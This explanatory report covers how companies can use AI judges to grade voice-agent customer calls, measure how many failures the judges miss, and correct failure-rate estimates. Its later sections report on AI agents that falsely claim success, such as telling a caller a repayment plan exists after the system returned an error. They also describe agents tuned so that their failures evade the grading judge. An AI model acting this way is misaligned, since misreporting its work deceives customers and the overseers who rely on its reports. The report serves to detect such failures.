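Picking one label out of 30 is harder than answering yes or no, and some outcomes may overlap, so the low scores in the last row don't mean that the models misunderstood half the calls. The percentages also measure agreement with labels stored in the company's systems, and nobody documented how those labels were made, so some apparent errors could be errors in the labels. Still, the scores are too low for a company to rely on a judge to pick a call's outcome from a long list. Most models in the comparison were small or inexpensive, and a stronger judge might do better.

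If errors are independent, a judge that answers each question with 87 percent accuracy has about a 25 percent chance (0.87^10) of getting all ten questions on a scorecard right. About three out of four scorecards would then contain at least one mistake.

The errors probably aren't independent, because a garbled transcript or a very long call can spoil several answers at once. When errors cluster like this, more scorecards are free of mistakes. If every error fell on the same 13 percent of calls, 87 percent of scorecards would be fully correct. If the errors were spread evenly, every scorecard could have at least one, since ten questions at 87 percent accuracy give an average of 1.3 errors per call. Laskar and colleagues don't report how many calls had no errors, so the share of fully correct scorecards for their models could be well above or below 25 percent.

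### Evidence and doubt

For each question, the judge should return an answer in a fixed format that software can read, along with a quotation from the transcript and a short reason. A reviewer can check the quotation in seconds, and software can confirm that it appears in the transcript. Omissions are harder to support with a quotation. If the agent skipped the identity check, the judge can quote the line where the agent first revealed account details, and a reviewer can see whether a check came before it.

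The order of these parts may matter. In their standard instructions, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues told their models to give the evidence first, then the reasoning, a confidence score and the answer. In their instructions for reducing bias, they told the models to give the answer first. They didn't test the effect of the order by itself. A language model writes from beginning to end, so if it has to answer first, it may use the explanation to defend that answer. Many recent models reason before they write anything, which makes the order less important, but putting the evidence first has no obvious drawback.

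#### When the evidence is missing

Under the instructions for reducing bias, models also had to answer "No" if the transcript contained no explicit evidence. For "Did the agent verify the caller's identity?", this is the cautious choice. But the paper's scorecard also includes "Did the agent avoid assisting the customer?", where "No" is the good answer, so missing evidence would count in the agent's favour. A company that uses this rule has to word its questions so that "No" is always the bad answer.

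Genesys lets its judge report that it has no evidence, and withholds answers when confidence is low. However, Genesys' *Agent auto complete form type* describes a form that the software submits without human review. The administrator must set a default answer to every question on this form. If the default for the identity check is "yes", a call where the judge found no evidence of a check can be recorded as one where the agent made the check. For a serious criterion, the default should be the answer that prompts someone to review the call.

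A judge may also choose an answer when none of the options fits. Laskar and colleagues tested this with tasks that included a "none" option. In one, the model matched customers' requests to a list of possible intents, and 144 of the 762 requests matched none of them. The decision model JEV was right on 92 percent of the requests that had a match but only 22 percent of those that didn't, and it picked an intent for the rest. Eight of the nine decision models recognised between 6 and 27 percent of the requests without a match. The ninth, Gemini-Decision-1, recognised 87 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, an ordinary language model, recognised 85 percent.

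These requests were synthetic, but the same weakness appeared when models had to choose which of three help articles answered a real customer's question. When none did, GPT-5.6 Luna answered correctly only 28 percent of the time. The scorecard questions allowed only yes or no, so the study doesn't show how often a judge would correctly answer "cannot tell" when grading a call. The energy supplier could measure this by cutting the identity check out of some transcripts, marking the gap as inaudible, and counting how often the judge still answers yes or no.

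#### Using the judge's confidence

If a judge reports its confidence, the company can accept the confident answers and send the rest to a stronger model or a person. On the two yes-or-no tasks, three of the decision models were right 91 to 96 percent of the time when they gave their answer a probability of at least 0.9. Confidence was much less useful on call outcomes. Four of the five best decision models were that confident on only 14 to 28 percent of calls, so the supplier would have to send at least 7,200 of its 10,000 calls to a stronger model or a person. The other model was that confident on 44 percent of calls but was right on only 75 percent of those.

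High confidence is also a poor safeguard against error when the right answer is "none". JEV made 14 confident errors in matching requests to intents, 12 of them on requests that had no match. A company should therefore test separately whether its judge can recognise missing evidence.

Genesys instead tracks how often people change the judge's answers. If they change the answers to a question too often, the software stops showing new answers to it until accuracy improves. This works only if people read the answers. If the software submits a form by itself, a lack of corrections could just mean that nobody read it.

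### Combining the answers

Managers usually want one number to track. 3CLogic's *Your Voice AI Agent Is Live. Can You Prove It's Performing?* describes a typical arrangement, in which individual scores from 0 to 10 are combined into scores for categories such as accuracy and compliance, and the category scores are combined into a weighted total. The weights determine how much a high score in one category can make up for a low score in another.

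AWS explains its calculation in *How point-based scoring is calculated in Connect Customer*. The software divides the points a call earned by the maximum and multiplies by 100. Questions the company has excluded from scoring count towards neither total. Bonus points count towards the points earned but not the maximum, so a score can exceed 100 percent. In one AWS example, a call earns 150 points out of 120 and scores 125 percent. An automatic fail sets the earned points to zero, either for the whole form or only for the section that contains the question.

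These options can produce very different results from the same call. Suppose the energy supplier's rubric has 100 points, 10 of them for the identity check, and a pass mark of 80. The agent skips the check and does everything else correctly:

| Scoring rule | Score | Verdict |
|---|---:|---|
| Weighted sum | 90 | Pass |
| Automatic fail for the whole form | 0 | Fail |
| Automatic fail for a 15-point security section only | 85 | Pass |
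| Weighted sum with 10 bonus points for rapport | 100 | Pass |
| Weighted sum, but the judge wrongly answers "not applicable" | 100 | Pass |

Under the weighted sum, the agent could read out a stranger's account details and still score 90. An automatic fail for the whole form prevents this, but an automatic fail for only the security section removes just the other five points in that section. The bonus hides the failure completely. AWS's *Amazon Connect Customer now supports points-based scoring in performance evaluations* (2026) gives strong rapport with the customer as an example of what might deserve a bonus. For a voice agent that is friendly on almost every call, this would add ten points to almost every score.

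The last row of the table assumes that the score excludes questions marked "not applicable", as Genesys describes for its own forms. The call then earns 90 points out of a possible 90. "Not applicable" is the right answer for a caller who only wants to know the opening hours, but if the judge chooses it wrongly, the calculation leaves out the failure.

Switching from percentages to points doesn't solve the problem by itself. AWS's announcement gives the example of a company that awards 40 points for resolving the customer's problem, 20 for compliance and 10 for a greeting. If those were the only questions, an agent that broke the compliance rules but did everything else would score 50 out of 70, or 71 percent. Points are more convenient on long forms, though. Kore.ai notes that if a form has 40 questions and the percentages must add up to 100, each question gets an average of 2.5 percent.

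Automatic fails magnify the effect of the judge's mistakes. Suppose a rubric has five automatic fails, and the judge wrongly reports each one on 2 percent of good calls. If these errors are independent, almost 10 percent of good calls will fail. Under a weighted sum, most of the same errors would lower the score by a few points without changing the verdict. It therefore makes sense to reserve automatic fails for breaches that would matter even on an otherwise perfect call, and to have a person check each fail while there are few enough to manage.

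Kore.ai's product also allows penalties, which subtract points when the agent misses a criterion. With a penalty of 30, the call without an identity check would score 60 and fail, while a call that also went wrong elsewhere would score lower. An automatic fail gives both calls a zero, whereas the penalty keeps the difference between them, which helps someone decide what to fix first. But the penalty has to be large enough that bonus points can't cancel it.

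### A fixed rule or an overall verdict

An overall verdict doesn't show how the judge weighed the criteria against each other, and that weighting may change from one call to the next. However, the verdict can reflect a problem that the rubric doesn't mention, such as a caller who becomes distressed.

Laskar and colleagues use a fixed rule for conversations handled by AI agents. Their judge reads the agent's instructions and policies, the conversation and the tool log. It decides how the task ended, whether the agent claimed an action it hadn't performed, and how well the agent did on five scales from 1 to 5. Software then passes the conversation if it meets all three of these conditions:

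- the agent completed the task, transferred the customer appropriately, or correctly recognised that the request was outside its scope
- the agent scored at least 4 for following the prescribed workflow
- the agent didn't claim any action it hadn't performed

This rule treats a justified transfer as a success, unlike a scorecard that gives marks for keeping the call away from humans. A conversation in which the agent invented an action fails even if it gets a high mark for communication. The company can also tighten the rule later and recalculate old verdicts without running the judge again. However, the rule ignores the judge's ratings for correct use of tools and for respecting guardrails, the limits on what the agent may do, though this gap is easy to find because the rule is fixed. An agent could get the lowest mark for guardrails and still pass, as long as the judge rated it as having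 followed the workflow.

The two approaches can be combined. The fixed rule determines the verdict, and the judge also answers an open question about whether anything else went seriously wrong. If it answers yes, a person reviews the call. Like the bug notes at Lumivate, these answers can reveal problems the rubric misses, but they will probably include many false alarms, so they shouldn't fail a call by themselves.

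To test how well cheaper models could apply their scheme, Laskar and colleagues compared the cheaper models' verdicts on 8,600 conversations with those of two stronger models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but not with human verdicts. GPT-5.6 Luna came closest to GPT-6.1 Sol, with the same pass-or-fail verdict on 91 percent of conversations and a kappa of 0.65. A much smaller model called lev matched GPT-6.1 Sol on 83 percent, but its kappa was only 0.15, so most of that agreement could have come from chance. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched on 79 percent but had a higher kappa, 0.44.

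Agreement also varied between criteria. The correlation between JEV's and GPT-6.1 Sol's ratings was 0.85 for communication but 0.30 for guardrails. Guardrail breaches may have been too rare for the models to show much agreement about them. These results can help a company decide whether a cheap judge can replace an expensive one, but they don't show that either judge is right, since both could miss the same failure.

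### Storing the result

The final score is the least useful part of the result to keep by itself. In AWS's system, a stored evaluation can include the percentage, the weight, and flags for "not applicable" and automatic fail. The flags let managers distinguish a call that scored zero because of one serious breach from one that went wrong throughout. A company should also keep each answer with its quotation, the version of the rubric, and the transcript as the judge received it.

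A call's score can also depend on which version of the AI judge grades it. Pulumi, which makes software for configuring cloud services, documents an Amazon Connect setting that specifies which AI version grades a form. If the energy supplier changes that version and the pass rate rises from 94 to 96 percent, the voice agent may not have improved. To find out, the supplier can have both versions grade the same few hundred old calls, but only if it has kept the transcripts and questions unchanged.

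Stored evidence is also more important for a voice agent than for human staff, because a voice agent won't object to an unfair mark as a person probably would. The supplier will discover the judge's mistake only if someone goes back to the call. Kore.ai's product lets human agents dispute their scores and can send the dispute to a different reviewer, but it doesn't offer this for AI agents.

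## Measuring how many failures the judge misses

Each week the judge flags about 600 of the energy supplier's 10,000 calls. Reviewing those 600 would show how many flags are false alarms, but not how many failures are among the 9,400 calls that passed. To estimate the judge's sensitivity, the share of failed calls that it flags, the supplier needs an audit sample: a random selection of calls for human review, including calls that the judge passed.

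### Drawing and labelling the calls

If the supplier drew 600 calls from the whole week, only about 36 would be flagged ones. It learns more from the same amount of work by drawing separately from the two groups, say 200 flagged calls and 400 passed ones. The reviewers might find this:

| Judge's verdict | Calls that week | Calls reviewed | Failures found | Estimated failures that week |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
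| Flagged | 596 | 200 | 107 | 319 |
| Passed | 9,404 | 400 | 20 | 470 |

The last column scales the counts up to the full week. Reviewers heard about one in three of the flagged calls but only one in 24 of the passed ones, so each failure they found among the passed calls represents about 24. The judge therefore flagged an estimated 319 of the week's 789 failed calls, a sensitivity of 0.40. Scaling is easy to forget, and without it the sensitivity would appear to be 0.84, because the judge flagged 107 of the 127 failed calls in the sample. Specificity, the share of good calls that the judge passes, is 0.97 with scaling and 0.80 without.

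Even 600 calls leave a lot of uncertainty. The estimate of missed failures is based on just 20 calls out of 400, which is compatible with about 310 to 710 missed failures a week. The sensitivity could plausibly be from 0.3 to 0.5.

Two people should label each call independently, using the recording and the company records but without seeing the judge's verdict. A reviewer who knows the judge passed a call may listen less closely. One careful reviewer isn't enough because people overlook defects too, as Zhang and colleagues found when two people read the same ordering conversations.

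That is also a reason not to settle disagreements by majority vote, since the person in the minority may be the only one who noticed the problem. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had three people label recordings of AI agents operating computers. When the three disagreed, two senior reviewers went through the recording together and decided. The process took about 800 hours and produced 1,019 labelled recordings. The supplier could bring in a third reviewer to ask whoever marked the call as a failure to point to where it went wrong.

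People will still disagree about some calls. Leaving these out would probably make the judge look more accurate than it is, because calls that divide people tend to be hard for AI models too. Sun and colleagues collected 284 hard cases, mostly ones on which their labellers had disagreed. The best of 27 AI judges got fewer than 70 percent of these right, and the average was 52 percent. Disputed cases can be common. In the three sets of human ratings that *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examines, raters reached only partial consensus on 29 to 60 percent of items. It makes sense to report the judge's results on clear and disputed calls separately.

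If trained reviewers keep disagreeing about a question, the question may be the problem. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) describes experts who rated conversations for conflict resolution and project management. Even after several rounds of calibration, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.45 to 0.64. An AI rater agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. When experts disagree this much, a judge's disagreement with one reviewer is only weak evidence that the judge is wrong.

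AI judges tend to make the same mistakes, so a second AI judge would be cheaper than human reviewers but would confirm many of the first one's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looks at 92 errors that one AI judge made on medical conversations. Three other judges gave the same wrong answer 56 percent of the time, about twice the baseline of 28 percent.

#### Measuring each type of failure

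The reviewers should also record which rubric question caused each call to fail, because a judge may spot one kind of failure reliably and miss another. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compares three AI judges with a human consensus on chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their agreement with the consensus, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, depending on the judge and the criterion.

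The supplier's sample contains 127 failed calls, or about 20 for each of the six types of failure if they were spread evenly. That is enough to tell whether a judge catches nearly all failures of one type or almost none, but not enough to measure precisely what share it catches.

For rare failures, the supplier can create its own test cases by altering good calls. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, did this with a simulated customer-support desk. The test had 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, each of which differed from a correct run by one planted fault. Three of the AI judges did as follows:

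| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small model, told to check each step | 99% | 100% |
| Larger model, shown only the request and the final reply | 61% | 33% |
| The same larger model, told to check each step | 86% | 0% |

The small model's sensitivity of 0.99 doesn't make it useful, because it also flagged every correct run. The last judge did much better, with no false alarms on 100 correct runs, but Mohammadi calculates that its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6 percent. At that rate, if 5 percent of real cases were faulty, only 55 percent of the judge's flags would be correct. Planted faults may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones, so they can supplement an audit sample but not replace it.

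### A random audit of 200 tax calls

The US tax agency, the IRS, has an independent inspectorate called TIGTA, which carried out a random audit of calls handled by human staff. TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026) covers five phone lines from February to May 2025. The auditors listened to 200 of almost 3.8 million recordings and found that staff had served the caller poorly on 52 of them, or 26 percent. Some of these calls had more than one problem:

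| Problem | Instances |
|---|---:|
| Call dropped, disconnected or not transferred | 22 |
| Excessive time on hold | 20 |
| Inaccurate information | 14 |
| Lack of courtesy, jargon or background noise | 7 |

A score for courtesy alone would have passed at least 45 of the 52 bad calls.

The auditors drew 100 calls from each of two departments, although one received far more calls than the other. They found problems on 18 percent of calls in the smaller department and 34 percent in the larger. Scaled up to all calls in both departments, these rates imply about 1.05 million poorly served callers, or 28 percent. These estimates are rough, and TIGTA gives ranges equivalent to 8 to 37 percent for the smaller department and 21 to 48 percent for the larger.

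The IRS also has its own reviewers, who grade a random sample of recordings. Comparing their score with the audit's could show how much they miss. TIGTA found that the two reviews identified similar kinds of problems, including failed transfers and poor courtesy, but its report gives no IRS quality score for the five lines. A fair comparison would need scores for the same lines and months, based on the same definition of a bad call. For example, TIGTA counted long holds as failures. If the IRS reviewers' form left them out, their score would be higher even if they made no mistakes.

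The auditors also discussed the problem calls with IRS managers to get their agreement. This could catch calls the auditors had wrongly failed, but not calls they had wrongly passed. Having two people label every call guards against both errors.

### Why agreement with reviewers is a poor measure

In round numbers, the energy supplier's audit found that 8 percent of calls fail and that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.97. Over a full week, that means:

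| | Judge flags the call | Judge passes the call | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Call truly failed | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| Call was truly good | 276 | 8,924 | 9,200 |
| Total | 596 | 9,404 | 10,000 |

The judge agrees with the reviewers on 9,244 calls, or 92.4 percent, but misses 480 of the 800 failures. As in the earlier example with 100 calls, a program that passed every call would agree with the reviewers almost as often, on 92.0 percent of calls.

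Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance if each kept their own overall failure rate but assigned it at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reviewers fail 8 percent of calls and the judge flags 5.96 percent. By chance, they would both fail a call 0.08 × 0.0596 of the time and both pass it 0.92 × 0.9404 of the time, for a total chance agreement of about 0.870. The observed agreement is 0.924, so kappa is (0.924 − 0.870) / (1 − 0.870), or about 0.42. The program that passes everything gets a kappa of zero, so we can at least use kappa to tell that program from the judge.

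But kappa treats a missed failure and a false alarm alike. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.87 would also have a kappa of 0.42. It would miss only 160 failures a week but wrongly flag almost 1,200 good calls, so the supplier would need far more staff to check its flags. Kappa also depends on how common failures are. If only 2 percent of calls failed, the original judge's kappa would drop to 0.26, even though the judge would recognise failed calls just as well. A company should report sensitivity and specificity with their margins of error, and kappa only as a supplement.

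### How often AI judges reject bad work

Some real judges have missed more than 60 percent of failures. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models to check AI-written feedback on students' computer programs. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six models. The judges generally accepted more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback, a sensitivity below 0.25. Their overall accuracy was still high because only about 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5 percent, but it also rejected 16 percent of the valid feedback.

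The models still missed most of the invalid feedback when their votes were combined. A majority vote caught 19 percent of it. A rule that rejected feedback when at least four of the 14 models marked it invalid caught 31 percent, and still accepted 95.5 percent of the valid feedback. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and judging code feedback differs from judging a phone call. Results from 2026 suggest that newer models can still be too lenient. Sun and colleagues tested 27 judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found that they accepted failed runs far more often than they rejected successful ones, especially when the agent had declared the task complete. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of five judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and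 Gemini 3.1 Pro, were more lenient than human experts, while GPT-5.4 was slightly stricter.

Judges aren't always lenient, though. When told to check each step, Mohammadi's larger model caught 86 percent of the planted faults without a false alarm. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), the two best individual judges flagged faulty runs 81 percentage points more often than matching safe ones. Sensitivity varies so much with the task, the evidence and the instructions that a company can't apply a published study's figure to its own calls.

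Even a good judge produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare enough. In the clinical study, 25 percent of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct if 1 percent of actions were faulty, compared with 63 percent if 5 percent were. At the energy supplier, 320 of the 596 flags (54 percent) are correct. Staff who check flagged calls can expect to find many good calls among them, and this alone doesn't mean the judge has become worse.

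### Correcting the failure rate

In the week of the audit, the supplier estimates directly from the reviewers' labels that there were 789 failures. In later weeks it may have only the judge's verdicts, but it can still use them to estimate the failure rate if the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

The flagged calls are a mixture of failures that the judge caught and good calls that it wrongly flagged:

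flagged rate = sensitivity × failure rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − failure rate)

Solving this for the failure rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

failure rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the supplier, this is (0.0596 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.40 + 0.97 − 1), or 0.0296 / 0.37, which is 8 percent. The formula is exact only if the inputs are. With the flagged rate fixed at 5.96 percent, small changes in the other two inputs have large effects:

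| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.40 | 0.97 | 8.0% |
| 0.30 | 0.97 | 11.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.97 | 6.3% |
| 0.40 | 0.96 | 5.4% |
| 0.40 | 0.98 | 10.4% |

If the supplier knows only that the sensitivity is between 0.30 and 0.50, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 6.3 to 11.0 percent. An error of one percentage point in specificity matters about as much as an error of ten points in sensitivity, because there are so many good calls that a one-point drop in specificity adds 92 false alarms a week.

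The correction fails if the judge flags nothing. In an audit, such a judge has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so the formula becomes 0/0. The judge would flag zero calls whether ten or 5,000 had failed. Zhang and colleagues make this point about the ordering agent's release check, which flagged no quality failures and so left no count to correct. Only human review can provide an estimate when the judge flags nothing.

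A judge that normally flags 6 percent of calls might also suddenly flag none. Correcting that result with the old sensitivity and specificity would give an estimated failure rate of about −8 percent. Since a negative rate is impossible, the supplier would know that something had changed, perhaps the judge itself or the software that passes it the transcripts.

### Combining the judge's verdicts with human labels

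If the supplier can label some randomly chosen calls every week, newer methods make better use of those labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the Rogan–Gladen correction with several of them, including prediction-powered inference (PPI). PPI starts from the failure rate in the labelled sample and uses the judge's scores to adjust for chance differences between that sample and the full set of calls.

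Suppose reviewers label 500 random calls and find that 8.8 percent failed. The judge flagged 7.0 percent of these calls but only 5.9 percent of the other 9,500, so the sample probably contains slightly too many bad calls. The estimate should come down:

estimated failure rate = failure rate in the sample + weight × (flagged rate in the other calls − flagged rate in the sample)

Basic PPI uses a weight of 1, which gives an estimate of 7.7 percent. A refined version, PPI++, uses the weight that makes the estimate most precise. That weight is low when the judge's flags are poor predictors of the true outcome. For the supplier's judge, the best weight is about 0.46, which gives an estimate of 8.3 percent.

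Chen and colleagues' formulas also show how much the judge contributes. If 8 percent of calls fail and the supplier labels 500 of its 10,000 calls, the approximate 95 percent margins of error are:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---:|
| Human labels alone | ±2.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±5.2 points |
| Basic PPI | ±2.5 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.2 points |

With a judge this weak, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a much less precise estimate than the human labels alone. PPI++ improves on the human labels, but only as much as labelling another 100 calls would. With a better judge, one with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, PPI++ would make the 500 labels about as informative as 1,900.

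Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on people's votes about which of two chatbots had given the better answer. They used two AI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, and kept only 10 percent of the human votes as labels. The 90 percent intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. Those from the Rogan–Gladen correction were 76 to 96 points wide, so they ruled out almost nothing. The judges' uncorrected verdicts gave much narrower intervals, but for some combinations of judge and chatbots these never contained the true value.

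The Rogan–Gladen correction is still useful when a company has no labels for the current week, because it can use sensitivity and specificity measured earlier, whereas PPI needs labels from the calls whose failure rate it estimates.

Managers may only want to know whether the failure rate is below some limit, such as 10 percent. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that converts the limit into the share of calls the judge would flag at that limit. If 10 percent of calls failed, the supplier's judge would flag 0.40 × 10 + 0.03 × 90, or 6.7 percent of all calls. It flags 5.96 percent, so the supplier seems to be within its limit.

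However, the test also has to allow for uncertainty in the sensitivity and specificity. If these are estimated from 40 failed calls and 460 good ones, the supplier could be confident, at the usual 5 percent risk of error, only if the judge flagged fewer than about 4.9 percent of calls. This judge is far too weak under the paper's rule for when an AI judge helps, and a test using the human labels alone would be better. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 would be good enough.

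Feng and colleagues found that tests built on PPI usually did better than their own, but theirs shows which of the judge's weaknesses causes the uncertainty. They also warn against using the same labels to choose a judge and to measure it. If the supplier tries ten sets of instructions for its judge and keeps the one with the best results, some of that success will be luck, so the supplier needs newly labelled calls to measure the version it chose.

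### When to measure again

These methods can mislead if a company relies on old measurements after something has changed. A new judge is the easiest change to deal with, because the supplier can have it grade the calls that people have already labelled, and no one has to listen to them again.

A newer judge isn't necessarily stricter or better. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient than the old one, while the new Gemma model may have been slightly stricter. The new version of Mistral-Small gave the same score to 93 percent of the proposals, which made its scores useless for telling them apart. It still wrote specific comments about each proposal, so someone reading a few of them might not have noticed the problem. Zhang and Yang propose a trial of about 200 gradings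 before switching versions.

Grading every call several times and averaging the results doesn't remove the need for such a trial. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found that repetition made scores more stable but no more accurate. It also found that upgrading a model could shift scores by as much as 13 percent of the scale.

Providers can change a model without announcing it. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) therefore recommends having the judge regularly re-grade a fixed set of labelled items. The items and their human labels never change, so a lasting shift in the judge's marks must come from the judge. In simulations, this method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. The statistical test needs to be chosen with care, because a common significance test, repeated after every new item, raised a false alarm in 75 percent of runs in which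 nothing had changed.

#### When the agent changes

Re-grading old calls can't show whether the judge works on a new voice agent, which may make different mistakes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the risk using two models that answered biology questions. One was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the AI judge was much worse at recognising that model's errors and correct answers than the other's. When Fiedler used the same sensitivity and specificity for both, the Rogan–Gladen correction made the better model look 33 points less accurate.

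The energy supplier could make the same mistake. Suppose it installs a new agent that still fails on 8 percent of calls, but whose failures are harder to spot, so the judge's sensitivity drops from 0.40 to 0.25. The judge now flags only 4.8 percent of calls, and the pass rate rises from 94.0 to 95.2 percent. If the supplier corrects the new pass rate using the old sensitivity, it gets a failure rate of 4.8 percent. Managers would believe that the new agent had prevented 320 failures a week, even though the true failure rate had not changed.

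The judge's accuracy can change even if the company replaces neither model. *PromptOps* (2026) notes that a fixed judge can stop agreeing with people when customers behave differently or the company's policies change. A new tariff, for example, might lead to calls about charges that the judge's instructions don't explain. The paper also warns that rewriting the instructions to fix known errors can cause new errors on calls that the judge used to grade correctly, so the supplier should test the new instructions on both the calls it misgraded and the calls it graded correctly.

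#### When the company tunes the agent to the score

A more serious problem arises when a company uses the judge's score to improve its agent. Suppose the supplier tries 20 versions of the agent's instructions and keeps the one with the highest pass rate. That version may prevent more failures, or it may just make failures harder for the judge to detect, even if nobody intended that. For example, telling the agent to confirm every payment plan in a confident sentence might raise the score without adding any more plans to customers' accounts.

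*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that strong enough optimisation will tend to satisfy the judge rather than the real goal whenever satisfying the judge is easier. Rewriting the judge's instructions brought only limited improvement in its experiments, so the paper recommends basing the final decision on fixed software checks. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses the rate at which a judge wrongly passes failures as a direct measure of the problem. For the supplier's judge, that rate is 60 percent before any tuning.

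A few rounds of tuning may do little harm. Zhang and Yang had proposals revised over six rounds in response to a judge's feedback and found no moderate or large gains specific to that judge. But each round started without memory of the earlier ones. A company may also tune its agent against the same score for months.

After tuning the agent, the supplier should label a new random sample of its calls, again drawn from both flagged and passed ones. If the pass rate has risen but reviewers find as many failures as before, the tuning has made the agent better at passing the judge's test without improving how it serves callers.

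## Checking the agent's claims against company records

Some failed calls look successful in the transcript. Suppose a caller owes the energy supplier £480 and offers to repay £40 a month. The voice agent explains the terms and asks the account system to create the plan. The system returns an error because an old plan is still open on the account. The agent then says, "That's all set up for you, and your first payment is on 1 January." The caller thanks the agent and hangs up. A judge that reads only the words has no reason to fail the call, but no plan exists, and in January the supplier starts chasing the full debt.

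A false success occurs when the agent says a task is done but the company record shows it is not. This can happen because the agent overlooks the system's reply. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, broke one tool call in each of a series of multi-step tasks to see how six language models reacted. The models treated explicit errors as a problem in 91 percent of trials, but believable wrong values in only 59 percent. They also reported problems in 27 percent of trials where nothing was wrong. Telling the models to check every result made no difference. The models were fairly small or old, but the pattern suggests that the supplier should worry less about error messages than about replies such as "request received", which an agent can mistake for confirmation.

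### How common false success is

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) is the largest study of the problem. It uses 9,876 text conversations from tau2-bench, a public test in which one AI model plays a customer and another handles the request with tools. Software then compares the final state of the database with the correct one. The agents, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, came from eight model families and failed 1,730 times.

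False successes made up 45 to 48 percent of failures in the airline and retail tasks, or about one in ten of all conversations in those tasks. In the telecom tasks they made up only 3 percent of failures. The simulated telecom customer could check the system's state independently, which may have stopped agents from making false claims. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since only one set of tasks allowed such checks and it differed in other ways. Someone phoning an energy supplier usually can't see the account system, so the airline and retail figures are probably the better guide.

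The rate also varied widely by model, from 13 percent of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Newer models still make false claims, at least in other kinds of work. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that control robots, three agent set-ups wrongly claimed success on 15, 27 and 34 percent of their failed attempts.

Advani's labels are based partly on the agent's wording. If a conversation had failed, software searched the agent's last message for phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed", and for admissions such as "I'm unable to". A message with a confident phrase and no admission counted as a false success. A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5 percent of them.

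This method identifies conversations in which the task failed but the agent sounded sure of success, even if the agent did take the action it mentioned. For example, if an agent cancelled a booking against airline policy and truthfully reported the cancellation, the conversation could still count as a false success. The share of failures in which the agent claimed an action it hadn't taken is therefore probably lower than 45 percent.

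### What the judges caught

Advani asked five AI judges how likely it was that each conversation had failed, and measured their accuracy by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine success. For example, if two false successes score 0.9 and 0.3 and two genuine successes score 0.4 and 0.2, the false success scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect judge would get 1, and random guessing would get about 0.5.

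The highest score any judge reached under any of the instructions Advani tried was 0.64, by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even giving the judges the full task specification, including the actions the agent was supposed to take, didn't help.

Much simpler software did better. Advani trained classifiers that use only the frequency of words and two-word phrases, and they reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks they had not seen in training. Advani also compared how many false successes each method would find if a company could review only the most suspicious conversations:

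| Conversations flagged | Found by the classifier | Found by the best judge |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 51% | 6% |
| 10% | 72% | 13% |
| 20% | 89% | 25% |

At the 10 percent setting, half of the classifier's flags were wrong.

The table exaggerates the classifier's advantage over the judge for two reasons. First, the study's precision figures imply that nearly half the conversations in the judge's test set were false successes, compared with about 7 percent in the classifier's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10 percent of its set could have found only about a fifth of the false successes. However, correcting for this difference raises the share the judge found only from 13 to about 15 percent. Second, the classifier's results imply an AUROC of around 0.9, so they seem to come from an easier test in which it had been trained on other conversations about the same tasks. On new tasks it would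 probably find less than 72 percent of false successes, though still far more than the judge.

The labelling also helps the classifier somewhat, because every false success contains a confident phrase by definition and a genuine success may not. But a classifier trained without the agent's last message did almost as well as one trained on that message alone, so it wasn't only detecting the phrases used for labelling.

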